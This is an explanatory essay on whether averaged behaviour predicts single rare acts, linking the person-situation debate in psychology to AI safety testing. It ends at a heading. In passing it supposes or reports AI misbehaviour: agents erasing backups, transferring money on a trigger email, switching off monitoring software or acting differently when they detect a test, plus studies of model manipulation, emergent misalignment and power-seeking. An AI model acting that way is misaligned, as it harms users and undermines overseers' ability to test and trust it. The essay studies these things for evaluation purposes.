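# Predicting a single rare act from averaged behaviour, in people and in AI systems

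## Epstein's aggregation principle and the question it leaves open

The aggregation principle is the claim, from personality psychology, that the average of many measurements of a person's behaviour is more stable and easier to predict than any one of those measurements. Seymour Epstein, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, argued for it in a series of papers that began in 1979. He was answering critics who doubted that people have traits, which are lasting tendencies to behave in certain ways that differ from person to person. Much of the field came to accept his answer. Epstein acknowledged that traits predict how people act on average but mostly fail to predict what somebody will do on one occasion.

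That limit now matters to people who test AI systems. A safety test usually yields an average, such as the share of several thousand runs in which a model did something harmful, but some of the failures people fear most would be single actions with severe consequences. Psychologists argued for decades about how much one can infer about a single act from an average.

### The dispute over traits

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel published a review of the evidence that personality tests predict behaviour. The debate that followed centred on correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely people's relative standing on one scale matches their relative standing on another. At 1 the match is perfect, and at 0 knowing someone's standing on one scale doesn't help predict their standing on the other. A correlation of .30 helps only a little. If both scales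 follow the usual bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people who score above average on a trait will also be above average on the behaviour, compared with 50 by chance.

*Lo que he aprendido tras 40 años de investigación en personalidad* (Epstein, 2002), the Spanish translation of a 1997 memoir, recalls Mischel's conclusion that when psychologists predicted behaviour from traits, the correlations generally did not exceed .30. Mischel also found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4 in studies that compared the same people's behaviour in two different situations. The most talkative guest at a party, for example, is unlikely to be the most talkative person in a seminar the next morning. Mischel and the psychologists who sided with him, the situationists, inferred that behaviour depends mainly on the immediate situation and that broad traits explain little, though Mischel made an exception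 for intelligence.

Epstein at first found the debate absurd. If people had no consistent tendencies, he reasoned, one could pick a spouse at random from the telephone book, and letters of recommendation would be useless. He suspected that the problem was in the research, which relied on unreliable measures of behaviour.

Reliability is the degree to which two independent measurements of the same thing agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it has low reliability, and its readings cannot correlate strongly with anything else. Psychologists had carefully checked the reliability of their questionnaires, but they had seldom checked the reliability of their measures of behaviour, which they had typically observed on only one or a few occasions. Epstein argued that the correlations stayed at .30 because researchers were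 comparing a decent measure of a trait with a very poor measure of behaviour.

Epstein's remedy was to treat each observed act as one question on a long test. Mischel had made an exception for intelligence, but Epstein pointed out that single questions in most intelligence tests also correlate with one another at less than .30 on average, and that the tests are highly reliable because they have many questions. He expected combining many acts to make measures of behaviour reliable in the same way. When he averaged people's daily records over more days, many of the correlations between the averages rose above .80.

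A person's behaviour on a given day reflects both a lasting tendency and the circumstances of that day, such as a bad night's sleep, a rude colleague or a noisy room. Over many days, these circumstances push behaviour in different directions and their effects largely cancel, so averaging gives an observer a better estimate of the tendency. Averaging does not reduce the effect of circumstances on any single day.

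### Two propositions and four ways of averaging

Epstein summed up his position in 1979 in two propositions, which Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, quotes in full. In paraphrase they run:

1. People's behaviour is stable on a wide range of variables, so long as one averages it over enough occurrences.
2. Self-ratings and ratings by others, standard personality questionnaires included, relate reliably to objectively recorded behaviour, so long as one samples the behaviour at an appropriate level of generality and averages it over enough occurrences.

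Both propositions depend on averaging, and Epstein offered none about single occurrences. According to Krahé, he saw traits as broad dispositions and thought nobody should expect them to predict single instances.

In 1980 Epstein distinguished four things a researcher can average over. Each kind of averaging removes a different source of chance variation and has a rough counterpart in testing an AI model.

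| Averaging over | Accident that it removes | Example from psychology | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | The quirks of one individual | Drawing a random sample of adults | Testing several models, or several versions of one |
| Stimuli or situations | Features of one task or setting | Making people fail at several kinds of task instead of one anagram puzzle | Varying the prompts, tools and surroundings |
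| Time | Whatever was special about one session, such as the experimenter's bad mood | Repeating the same measurement on other days | Running the same prompt many times |
| Modes of measurement | The distortions of one instrument | Combining several measures of extraversion | Using several graders or scoring methods |

The four kinds of aggregation are not interchangeable. Krahé remarks that averaging over subjects is in a sense counterproductive for studying how consistent one individual is, because a group average doesn't show any one person's behaviour. Similarly, a tester who runs one prompt ten thousand times learns a great deal about that prompt but nothing directly about the next one. Epstein warned that inappropriate aggregation loses information and can lower both reliability and validity (whether a measure captures what it is supposed to). He also insisted that researchers may average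 as broadly or as narrowly as their purpose requires, within one situation or over a representative sample of everyday ones.

Most psychological experiments examine behaviour in one situation on one occasion. If behaviour depends as heavily on the situation as Epstein's opponents, the situationists, maintained, the results of these experiments should often fail to generalise. Epstein suspected that this explained some of the resistance he met. The same reasoning applies when an AI model misbehaves in one contrived set-up. Such a demonstration is weak evidence of a general tendency, but it does prove that the act is possible, which an average over other situations could easily have missed.

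### Fleeson's verdict

In 2004 the psychologist William Fleeson declared in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that the dispute was ending because both sides had turned out to be right. His method let him study single moments and averages in the same data. In a typical study, participants carry a handheld computer for a few weeks and, several times a day, rate from 1 to 7 how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectually engaged their current behaviour is. These ratings give a distribution of behaviour for each person on each trait.

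The same person's behaviour varied from one occasion to the next about as much as their emotions did, and more than people's averages differed from one another. Fleeson therefore sided with the situationists on momentary behaviour. But people's averages for one week correlated at around .9 with their averages for another, which he ranked among the highest correlations in psychology. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, about 86 of every 100 people who are above average in one week will be above average in the other. The trait psychologists were right about trends. Fleeson advised researchers to use traits to predict how someone acts over a stretch of time, and to study responses to situations when they want to know how someone will act at a given moment.

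His list of the things that traits predict well includes happiness, distress, career success, marital satisfaction and length of life. Nearly all of these result from thousands of small acts, so a good forecast of someone's average behaviour also predicts these outcomes well, and it matters little that any single act remains unpredictable.

Cases where one act decides the outcome are different, and people already treat such acts differently in everyday language. Krahé cites an argument by Rorer and Widiger that people will regard someone as violent after a single attack on a policeman at a rally, but will not regard someone as peaceable just because they have no record of violence. She also describes a study of 150 trait words by Rothbart and Park, which found that unfavourable words such as "cruel" need fewer instances to confirm than favourable ones and more to refute. The argument and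 the study concern how people use words and do not establish that the judgements are accurate, but they suggest that people do not simply average where the harm is serious.

Fleeson also observed that people differ reliably in how much their behaviour varies, as well as in its average. If two people have the same average level of hostility, the one whose hostility varies more is more likely to do something extreme, and their averages don't show this difference. Fleeson left open what variability signifies, and his evidence comes from ordinary behaviour such as being talkative or organised. A study of a few weeks' ordinary behaviour can't show much about how often people commit acts they commit at most once in their lives.

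### When the failure is one action

An AI model's score on a safety test is an aggregate in Epstein's sense. Testers give the model many prompts, often several times each, and compute the share of runs in which it, for example, refused a dangerous request or kept to its instructions. Repeating the test with a comparable set of prompts will probably give nearly the same score. As an average, the score is useful for tasks such as comparing two models or noticing that a new version has become worse.

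Suppose that in one run out of 10,000 the model, working as an agent with access to a company's computers, erases the backups. Its score falls from 100% to 99.99%. If the test also counted rude replies and clumsy refusals, that drop would be too small to distinguish from noise, and someone who read only the score could not tell this model from one that had been rude once. More runs would make the score steadier but would not make the erasure any easier to see in it. The tester can and should record severe acts separately instead of averaging them with trivial ones. The harder problem is that severe acts are rare, which here means that they occur so seldom that an ordinary test will probably not contain one, so the separate record will usually show zero.

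A zero can arise in three different ways, and what a tester can do about it depends on which one occurred.

**Some rare acts could occur on almost any occasion but are very unlikely on each one.** Suppose a model deletes files it should not touch in one coding task out of every 100,000. A test of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly include no such deletions, but once users have given the model a million tasks, about ten users will have lost files. Epstein's principle works best for this kind of act because the unknown is a rate (the share of occasions on which the act occurs), which is itself an average. The obstacle is the number of runs needed to estimate roughly how many users will lose files, and even then one cannot predict which users they will be.

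A model may behave well everywhere except in one rare situation, where it misbehaves nearly every time. For instance, it might transfer money whenever an email combines a claim of authority with a particular kind of deadline. If the test contains no such email, a thousand runs will give a thousand clean results. To find the misbehaviour, the tester would have to add the situation that triggers it.

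A powerful enough situation can make behaviour on a single occasion quite predictable. Epstein spent years studying novice parachutists, whose reactions in the hours before a jump were so alike that statistical analysis often seemed superfluous to him. When he replaced the jump with the threat of an electric shock in the laboratory, he could not reproduce the pattern. He therefore suggested studying intensely involving events such as the jump as an alternative to averaging. Krahé summarises an objection to Epstein from Monson and colleagues, who argued that averages over many behaviours correlate better with traits partly because a larger collection is more likely to include at least one setting in which behaviour is predictable. They urged researchers to look for the conditions under which single acts become predictable, which is more useful than averaging for someone worried about one act.

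Some acts are possible only in unprecedented circumstances. A bookkeeper may once in a career have sole control of a fortune, and an AI agent may for the first time hold the permissions to switch off the software monitoring it. There is no rate to estimate, because these circumstances have never occurred before. Past averages are still some evidence, just as thirty honest years count in the bookkeeper's favour. How much they count depends on how closely the new opportunity resembles the old ones, which the averages don't measure.

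The first two kinds can produce the same overall rate. One harmful act per 100,000 uses may mean that every use carries a tiny risk, or that one use in 100,000 presents a situation in which the model almost always fails. If testers have caught even one failure, they can often find out which it is by running the same prompt many more times. The failure will recur almost every time if the situation triggers it, and hardly ever if every use carries a tiny risk. Intermediate cases exist, and a model might well fail in a third of its runs on a handful of odd prompts.

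Engineers can copy an AI model and simulate the critical moment as often as they like, which no psychologist could do with the bookkeeper. To the extent that the simulation is faithful, this turns an unprecedented opportunity into a rare situation that they can test. If the model behaves differently because it detects the simulation, they have measured its behaviour in a different situation.

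## Checking what was averaged: repeated occasions or different situations

Before relying on an average, a reader needs to know what the researchers averaged over. If they measured a behaviour repeatedly in the same circumstances, the average shows how stable it is over time. Measuring it in different circumstances can also show whether it is consistent across situations. For example, a student who arrives on time for every Monday lecture but hands in every essay late is stable within each setting but inconsistent across the two.

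Anyone worried about a rare act usually needs to know how consistent behaviour is across situations, because the act may well occur in circumstances the test did not include. Personality psychologists spent much of the 1980s arguing over how much averaging can reveal about this consistency.

### Pupils' tests and students' diaries

In the 1920s the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested about 11,000 pupils on honesty, self-control and altruism, recording what the children did instead of asking them what they would do. In one altruism test, each child received a case of school supplies and could give some away. Any two tests correlated at only about .20. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, about 56 of every 100 children who were above average on one test were also above average on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that children mostly learn particular habits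 for particular situations.

Half a century later, defenders of traits used the same data. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983), in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity*, pointed out that the five altruism tests, combined into a battery, correlated .61 with the pupils' reputation for altruism among teachers and classmates. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier .20, which is the correlation between one test and another. Together, the two figures imply that a single test correlated with reputation at about .37 on average. Combining the five tests therefore raised the correlation with reputation from about .37 to .61, which is a worthwhile gain but a good deal smaller than a rise from .20 to .61.

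A reputation is a kind of average, because teachers and classmates form it over months. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, suggested that this is one reason observers' ratings can look more consistent than single recorded acts. In one study they cite, observers' ratings of young delinquents in different situations correlated at .42 for apathetic behaviour and .52 for angry or defiant behaviour. An older study that measured punctuality act by act found little consistency.

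Hartshorne and May's battery combined different tests, whereas Epstein's 1979 studies combined measurements from different days. In the first of the four studies that Krahé describes, people recorded their emotions every day for a month. For six pleasant emotions, such as feeling happy or calm, reports from the first day correlated with those from the second at .36 on average. When Epstein averaged each person's reports over the odd days and, separately, over the even days, the two averages correlated at .88. Splitting the month this way is a sensible precaution because a gradual change, such as the approach of exams, affects both halves about equally.

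In the other studies, Epstein used evidence beyond self-reports. Acquaintances recorded subjects' impulsive and sociable behaviour for fourteen days, and researchers spent twelve days recording objective measures ranging from heart rate to borrowing a pencil from the tutor. Stability rose as Epstein added days in these studies too. In the fourth study, the fourteen-day averages correlated substantially with standard personality questionnaires.

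Pairs of single days gave erratic results. Reports of self-punishment on the first two days correlated at −.04, while reports of releasing tension correlated at .81. Those two days alone would have suggested that the first tendency didn't exist and the second was almost fixed. Over the month, most of the correlations settled between .70 and .90. Epstein also calculated the agreement separately for each person, and for pleasant emotions it ranged from .13 to .95, so a month of averaging had not produced a stable picture of everybody. Krahé notes that the least stable people may still follow a pattern that changes over time.

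Day, Marshall and colleagues (1983), in *Some cautionary notes regarding the use of aggregated scores*, urged care in using averages to measure how stable behaviour is. At least one good reason for care comes from the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows as measurements are added. For a single-day correlation of .36 and fifteen days in each half of the month, it predicts a correlation of .89 between the averages. Epstein found .88, which therefore adds little information to the .36. Even if two single days correlated at only .05, averages over a hundred days each would correlate at about .84. A high correlation between averages shows that people differ in some lasting way, but the difference may be far too small to show on any particular day.

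Later psychologists also objected that a person's odd days and even days usually contain the same job, the same flatmates and the same journey to work. If one student lives with quarrelsome people and another lives alone, their average anger will differ reliably for as long as they live there, even if the two would react identically in the same home. Epstein's correlations describe people in their usual surroundings, so they could stay high even if everyone would behave differently after moving house.

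### The Carleton study

Walter Mischel, whose 1968 review had started the dispute over traits, returned to it with Philip Peake in *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency* (1982). They observed 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota on 19 measures of conscientiousness, such as going to lectures, handing in assignments on time and keeping a tidy room. Because they repeated the measures, they could calculate how well the same students' behaviour agreed across occasions and across situations, first for single observations and then for averages over occasions.

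| Correlation between | Single observations | Averages over occasions |
|---|---|---|
| The same measure at different times (stability) | .29 | .65 |
| Different measures of conscientiousness (consistency) | .08 | .13 |

Averaging more than doubled stability but left consistency very low. By the bell-curve calculation, about 73 of every 100 students who were above average on a measure in one set of observations would also be above average on it in another set, but only about 54 would be above average on a different measure.

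The low consistency does not seem to come mainly from noise in the averages. A standard correction for noise divides the correlation between two measures by their reliability, which here gives .13/.65 = .20. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages from many pairs of measures, but it suggests that the correlation between two measures would not have risen much above .20 even if Mischel and Peake had watched the students for years. Averaging over more occasions removes the accidents of particular days, but it does not remove whatever makes a student tidy in her notes and careless about deadlines, because that is the same every day.

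Mischel and Peake accepted averaging over occasions but objected to averaging over situations, which Epstein also recommended. They thought a total score for conscientiousness bypassed the question of whether a student who is conscientious in one setting will be conscientious in another. They also argued that such a total removes useful information about how people adjust their behaviour to different situations. Mischel thought that people believe in broad traits because they notice how stable others' behaviour is over time.

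### What the replies established

Epstein replied to Mischel and Peake in *The stability of confusion* (1983) that he had never claimed single acts agree closely across situations. By his comparison with intelligence tests, a weak correlation between two measures is no more of a problem than a weak correlation between two test questions. The Carleton figures can support his position. If 19 measures correlate with one another at .13 on average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their total a reliability of about .74, which is respectable for a psychological test.

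Rushton and colleagues made a similar case for developmental psychology. They argued that researchers had often measured people's thinking, their behaviour or both too few times to find a link between the two, for instance between moral judgement and altruistic behaviour.

Krahé reports that Conley (1984) and Paunonen and Jackson (1985) reanalysed the Carleton data with methods they considered more appropriate and found substantially higher consistency than Mischel and Peake had. She concluded that stability and consistency were more closely related than the original analysis suggested.

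Diener and Larsen had 42 students at the University of Illinois wear alarm watches for six weeks. The watches went off at two random times a day, and each time the students recorded how they felt, whether they were working or relaxing, how much company they had, and whether the situation was typical or novel. The resulting 3,512 reports let the researchers average each student's feelings within one kind of situation and compare that average with the student's average in another kind. The averages tended to be highly stable and highly consistent, whereas single responses seldom showed much consistency. Average positive feelings over three weeks had a stability of .79, and average negative feelings .81. Students who were consistent across one pair of situations also tended to be consistent across others.

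These results seem to support traits more strongly than the Carleton study does, but they concern feelings rather than actions. Diener and Larsen had expected feelings to be more consistent than actions, since each situation rewards and punishes different actions. A person can feel equally gloomy at the office and at a party, but the two places call for different behaviour.

Whether different behaviours can usefully be averaged together also depends on the kind of behaviour. Krahé describes a study by Moskowitz, who recorded five forms of dominant behaviour in children, such as giving commands, and five forms of dependent behaviour, such as asking for help, over eight weeks. Each form became more stable when averaged over all eight weeks. For dominance, four forms combined predicted the fifth better than any one of them did alone, as Epstein would have expected. The forms of dependency showed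 little coherence with one another, even after averaging. Predicting a behaviour left out of the average, as Moskowitz did, is a fair way to test whether a broad score means anything, since it doesn't presuppose the answer.

Most psychologists came to accept that the average correlation between behaviour in different situations is low but above zero. The dispute lasted so long partly because the two sides wanted to predict different things. Epstein wanted to know whether a total over many situations measures a person dependably, and the Carleton total, at about .74, probably did. Mischel and Peake wanted to know how well behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another, and for the same students that correlation was .13. A tester worried about one particular act in one particular setting has the same question as Mischel and Peake.

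### Repeated runs of one prompt

Many moral tests of language models assume that a model has stable values or character traits. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) connects this assumption with the dispute over human character traits, including experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. The researchers took no side in the dispute but used it as a guide for testing language models for similar biases.

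For a model, runs of one prompt are the repeated occasions and different prompts are the different situations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adapts psychologists' checks of both kinds to models. Test-retest reliability is agreement between independent runs of the same prompt with the same settings. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between prompts that mean the same thing but differ in wording. People give different answers on different days partly because their mood changes or they get tired. A model that begins every run afresh has no such history, so its answers vary instead because of random choices during text generation, small rounding differences in the computation, and unannounced updates by the provider.

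Models can be extremely stable when the same situation is repeated. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and completed a questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms, with 50 independent runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the scores was on average only 2 to 4% of the mean for five of the models and 7.7% for the sixth. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs gave the same answer. Epstein would have needed months of diaries to get averages that steady, whereas these researchers would have learned almost as much from a single run as from the other 49.

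The same researchers then put five of the models through nine neutral exchanges before measuring again. In four of the five, the symptom scores rose as the conversation went on. Fifty fresh conversations could not have revealed this, because each one was measured at the same point. Conversation length is part of the situation, so an average taken only from short exchanges leaves out how a model behaves in longer ones.

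*Stable Personas* (2026) measured assigned personas in two ways over longer conversations. The models' ratings of their own personas changed by at most 0.2 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns. But observers' ratings of the models' behaviour fell over the conversation, by 3.5 points for the strongest personas and 2.4 for the moderate ones. Averaging the self-ratings over more runs would have measured the models' self-reports more precisely without revealing this change in behaviour. This matters for safety tests that ask a model what it would do in a dangerous situation.

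Reliability figures for models also depend on what researchers treat as the individual. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, distinguishes two approaches. Some researchers treat a model as a single respondent and check whether its answers stay consistent after small changes to a test, such as reordering the options. Others treat one model as a population, prompting it to play many characters and calculating reliability across them. Some of the high reliabilities reported, especially for larger models trained to follow instructions, come from this second method. They show that the model plays its assigned characters consistently, which is useful for simulating survey respondents. A safety tester who wants to know how the model behaves without an assigned character needs the first kind of evidence.

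### Rewording the prompt

Rewording a prompt is a small change of situation, and it can reveal variation that repeated runs miss. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example. Testers often use one language model to judge the output of another, and they sometimes check the judge by having it score the same answers repeatedly. If the judge's settings make it give the same score every time, its reliability comes out at a perfect 1.000. But every run uses the same wording of the scoring instructions, so the check can't show whether a different wording would have produced different scores.

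The researchers recommended having the judge score every answer under several wordings and estimating how much of the variation comes from the wording. They tested the method on simulated data with 210 answers and three wordings, and on average it recovered the true amounts. In one simulated case, the wording contributed a variance of .362 and everything else .090, so the wording accounted for about four-fifths of the disagreement between scores of the same answer. In another, the judge always gave an answer the same score under the same wording, but changing the wording still changed the scores. Three wordings give only an imprecise estimate, but it is more informative than a figure of 1.000 that would have been the same whatever effect the wording had.

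Generalizability theory, a branch of the theory of psychological measurement, provides the general method. It splits the variation in a set of scores into parts, one for each thing that the researchers varied. In the simplest case, results differ between prompts with a variance of A, and between runs of the same prompt with a variance of B. The average over P prompts, each run R times, then has an error variance of

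A/P + B/(P × R).

Running the same prompts more times reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. Once that error is small, further runs waste money, and only new prompts will make the average more accurate for the wider set of prompts the testers drew from.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses this approach to audit the brands that chatbots recommend. It estimates how much variation comes from each source, then uses those estimates to project how reliable an audit would be with more repeated queries or more models. An auditor can then decide whether to pay for more queries or more models.

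Adding more prompts does not reduce every source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates test items, wordings and repetitions, whose effects average out as researchers add more of each, from choices that stay fixed throughout a test. These include the model, the scoring method and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. If a tester uses one temperature and one grader throughout, collecting more data will not show what results a different temperature or grader would have given. The paper recommends trying several set-ups, or at least reporting how much the result depends on the set-up.

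The wording of a prompt doesn't always matter much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three common families of prompts: a plain one, one that asks the model to reason step by step, and one that imitates the retrieval of documents. The choice of prompt family, including its interaction with the choice of model, accounted for little of the variation compared with other sources. Testers can't know whether wording matters in their own case without trying several wordings, which usually takes little effort.

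*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) concludes that many measurements of language models fall well below the usual standards of reliability under realistic conditions. Low reliability limits what a score can predict, because a measure's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For example, a score with a reliability of .50 can correlate with real behaviour at no more than about .71.

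### Changing the task

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) asked a question close to Mischel and Peake's about manipulation by AI models, and reached a similar answer. It measured how often advanced models manipulated others in five environments, including a debate, a sales task and a simulated village, and ranked the models in each by how often they manipulated under a permissive framing. The average correlation between two environments' rankings was .055. Four of the ten correlations were negative, and none exceeded .55. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales task. Choosing the model that manipulated least in one environment would therefore have given hardly any assurance about how it would behave in another.

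Noise and a narrow range of rates could also explain part of this result. If each environment gives only a rough estimate of each model's rate, the rankings will disagree even when each model has a real tendency that holds across environments. If all the models manipulate at about the same rate, there are few real differences to rank. A narrow range will be common in safety testing, where most models score close to perfect.

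The design of the Carleton study suggests how to check for both. A tester can split the runs within each environment into two halves and rank the models in each half. If the rankings from the two halves of the sales task agree closely, but the sales task and the debate rank the models differently, the difference between the situations is real. If the two halves also disagree, the test is too noisy, or the models too similar, to support a conclusion about consistency. This requires no new data, as long as the testers keep their results separate by environment.

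Keeping repeated occasions separate from different situations also answers the objection that averaging over situations hides what matters. A model that misbehaves in 2% of runs across twenty tasks may have misbehaved in 40% of runs on one task and never on the other nineteen. A customer who uses it only for that one task would then see the misbehaviour in about 40% of runs.

It can also be hard to tell whether two tasks measure the same tendency. A test report may count both hard bargaining in a sales task and deceiving an ally in a game as manipulation, even though the two have little in common. Buss and Craik, whose work Krahé describes, dealt with a similar problem in people by asking independent raters how typical each act was of a trait before counting how often people did it. They also recognised that some acts belong to several traits. Designers of safety tests could reasonably use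 such ratings too, but ratings would not have settled the Carleton dispute. Going to lectures and handing in work on time are both plainly typical of conscientious students, but students who do one more often don't necessarily do the other more often.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) examined which changes of situation most alter the behaviour of models deliberately trained to misbehave. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. The researchers trained models on harmful answers that combined one subject area with one kind of task, such as tutoring or giving a critique, and then tested them on other combinations. The paper reports that misbehaviour remained substantial when the subject changed and the task stayed the same, but dropped sharply when the task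 changed, even between similar subjects. Prompts within a single combination also differed in how much misbehaviour they brought out.

If the pattern holds for misbehaviour that nobody deliberately trained, a test that asks one kind of question about fifty subjects covers fewer situations than it seems to. The same fifty prompts would be better used on five kinds of task in each of ten subject areas. But it is very uncertain whether the pattern holds there, because a tendency that researchers have just trained into a model with one kind of example may stay closer to that example than a tendency the model acquired in ordinary training.

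Testers could save effort if they could predict which behaviours go together. People can do this for one another to some extent. In 1986, Epstein and a colleague asked people to estimate how strongly pairs of everyday behaviours were related, and the estimates agreed significantly with the correlations measured in earlier studies. The evidence so far is less encouraging for language models. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened one tendency in a model at a time, by instructions, examples or further training, and measured what happened to its other tendencies. Some harmless changes had unwelcome side effects. For example, a model trained to claim that it was sentient often became more inclined to seek power. They also observed changes that did not depend on which tendency they had targeted.

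Hunter and colleagues then tried to forecast these side effects. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model than the ones they were changing, predicted them slightly better than those models did. Both did worse than methods that used measurements from other models or from other ways of strengthening the same tendency. No method was clearly best, and they concluded that such effects remain hard to predict.

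## Calculating what an average says about one act

Suppose the next occasion comes from the same mix of situations that a tester has already measured and averaged. The average will then predict another average well, but the next single act much less well. A short calculation gives the size of this gap, which is very large for rare acts.

### From one occasion to many

As before, suppose each measurement of a person's behaviour is the sum of a lasting tendency and chance effects on that occasion, which are unrelated to the tendency and to one another. Let the measurements have a variance of 1 across people, with r of it coming from the tendency and 1 − r from the chance effects. Measurements from two occasions share only the tendency, so their correlation is r.

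Averaging k occasions leaves the tendency as it was and divides the variance of the accidents by k. The average therefore has a variance of r + (1 − r)/k. Two averages over separate sets of k occasions still have only the tendency in common, so the correlation between them is r divided by that variance, which simplifies to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which gave a value close to Epstein's .88. As k grows, the correlation approaches 1 for any r above zero.

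A single new act still has all of its accidents, since nobody has averaged them away. The correlation between an average of k occasions and one new occasion is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r),

which never exceeds √r, however large k becomes. When single occasions correlate at .20, the two formulas give the following figures:

| Occasions averaged | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new occasion |
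|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 10 | .71 | .38 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .45 |

Observing people on ten occasions gives most of the accuracy that averaging can provide in predicting a single act. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier, of every 100 people who were above average over ten occasions, about 75 would be above average over another ten, but only about 62 on the next single occasion. If the first average covered unlimited occasions instead of ten, the 62 would rise only to 65.

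For the pleasant emotions in Epstein's diaries, where r was .36, the second formula gives a correlation of about .57 between a fifteen-day average and one further day. Averaging over more days could raise this to at most .60.

Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, derive this ceiling for tests in general. They define a person's true score as the expected score over infinitely many repetitions. Researchers usually apply the ceiling to an unreliable test, such as the earlier example with a reliability of .50. Here the unreliable measurement is the single act, so improving the test cannot remove the ceiling.

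Their example of trainee pilots shows how much uncertainty remains. Flying scores have a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of .5. If a trainee scores 70 on one flight, the best estimate of their true score is 60, because part of the 70 was probably luck. Even an instructor who knew the true score was exactly 60 would have to expect anything from about 32 to 88 on the next flight.

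The calculation assumes that any two occasions are equally alike, but occasions close together in time are often more similar than distant ones. Somebody who is furious at nine o'clock may well be short-tempered at ten. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster has only the person's record. Someone who also knows the circumstances of the next act can predict it more accurately than the √r ceiling allows.

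### The actuarial view of acts

Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, define a trait as a summary of past acts. On their view, "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period Mary performed many arrogant acts compared with a norm. The statement neither explains any particular act nor rules out lapses. It supports only what they call actuarial forecasts, much as an insurer uses past claims to estimate next year's total without knowing who will crash. If one person performs more dominant acts than another during a week of observation, they expect that person to go on doing so, but they make no forecast about any particular meeting.

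They argued that a fair test of a trait must therefore average both past and future acts. Researchers who use a count of past acts to predict one future act, rather than a count of future acts, have chosen the wrong outcome.

In one study, researchers collected 100 acts for each of six traits, including dominance and aloofness, and asked 100 students which ones they had performed. The average correlation between two acts of the same trait ranged from .07 for aloofness to .14 for dominance, while the reliability of the trait totals ranged from .89 to .94. For 100 acts, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .88 when the average correlation is .07 and .94 when it is .14, so the high reliabilities come from adding up a hundred weakly related answers.

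Krahé describes an earlier study in which Buss and Craik compared standard questionnaires with the dominance acts. The questionnaires correlated at only .10 to .20 with single acts, but at .31 to .67 with a tally of the 25 most typical ones. Single acts were hard to predict even though the students reported whether they had ever done each one, presumably because an act as specific as forbidding somebody to leave a room needs an opportunity as well as a dominant character.

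Krahé notes that most studies of this kind relied on people's memories of their own acts, a weakness that the psychologist Jack Block had criticised. The acts were also common. The share of students who had performed a typical act ranged from 41% for quarrelsome acts to 79% for agreeable ones.

### When the act is rare

If each occasion is scored 1 when the act happens and 0 when it doesn't, a person's or model's tendency is the rate at which the act happens. When the rates across a group average m, scores on single occasions have a variance of m(1 − m), and r is the variance of the rates divided by m(1 − m).

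In baseball, a batting average is roughly the share of a player's turns at bat that produce a hit. Revelle and Condon give a mean of .260, a standard deviation of .0275 and a reliability of about .38 from one year to the next, so players' true rates have a standard deviation of about .017. A single turn has a variance of .26 × .74, or about .19, so r is about .0015 and the ceiling is about .04. A scout who knew every player's exact ability would be almost no better than chance at predicting who gets a hit on a given turn. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it takes about 410 turns, close to a regular player's season, to reach the reliability of .38.

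Now take a group of AI models whose true rates of some harmful act average 1 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 1 in 10,000. The variance of the rates is .00000001 and the variance of a single occasion is about .0001, so r is about .0001. Every other figure follows from the same formulas:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two single occasions | .0001 |
| The exactly known rate and one occasion | .01 |
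| A test of 1,000 runs and another such test | .09 |
| A test of 1,000 runs and the total over a million occasions | .30 |
| The total over a million occasions and another such total | .99 |

The .30 is the square root of the test's reliability (.09) multiplied by the square root of the total's (.99). The test's reliability is low because a thousand runs produce a tenth of a failure on average, so at least 90 of every 100 models must show none. Those models all get the same score, even though one's true failure rate may be many times another's. Reaching a reliability of .50 would take about 10,000 runs per model, and .90 would take about 90,000. Drawing a conclusion about one model from a test with no failures requires a separate calculation.

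A tester can use an average rate to predict whether a rare act will ever happen, but not on which occasion. Suppose the tester knows that a model commits a harmful act on exactly 1 in 10,000 occasions. The best forecast for any single occasion is that the act will not happen, which is correct 9,999 times in 10,000 and wrong every time the act occurs. Over a million occasions, however, the tester can expect about 100 harmful acts and be practically certain of at least one.

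If the rate is p and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one act in n occasions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an act occurs at a rate of one in a million, the chance that it happens at least once in a million occasions is about 63%. At one in ten million, the chance is about 10%. So, given a good estimate of the rate, whether the act will ever happen can be quite predictable even when its timing is not. A person who faced one such occasion a day would need about 2,700 years to reach a million, but a widely used model may reach it quickly. Whether the act will ever happen therefore matters more for models than it did for Epstein's subjects.

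### Alarms and base rates

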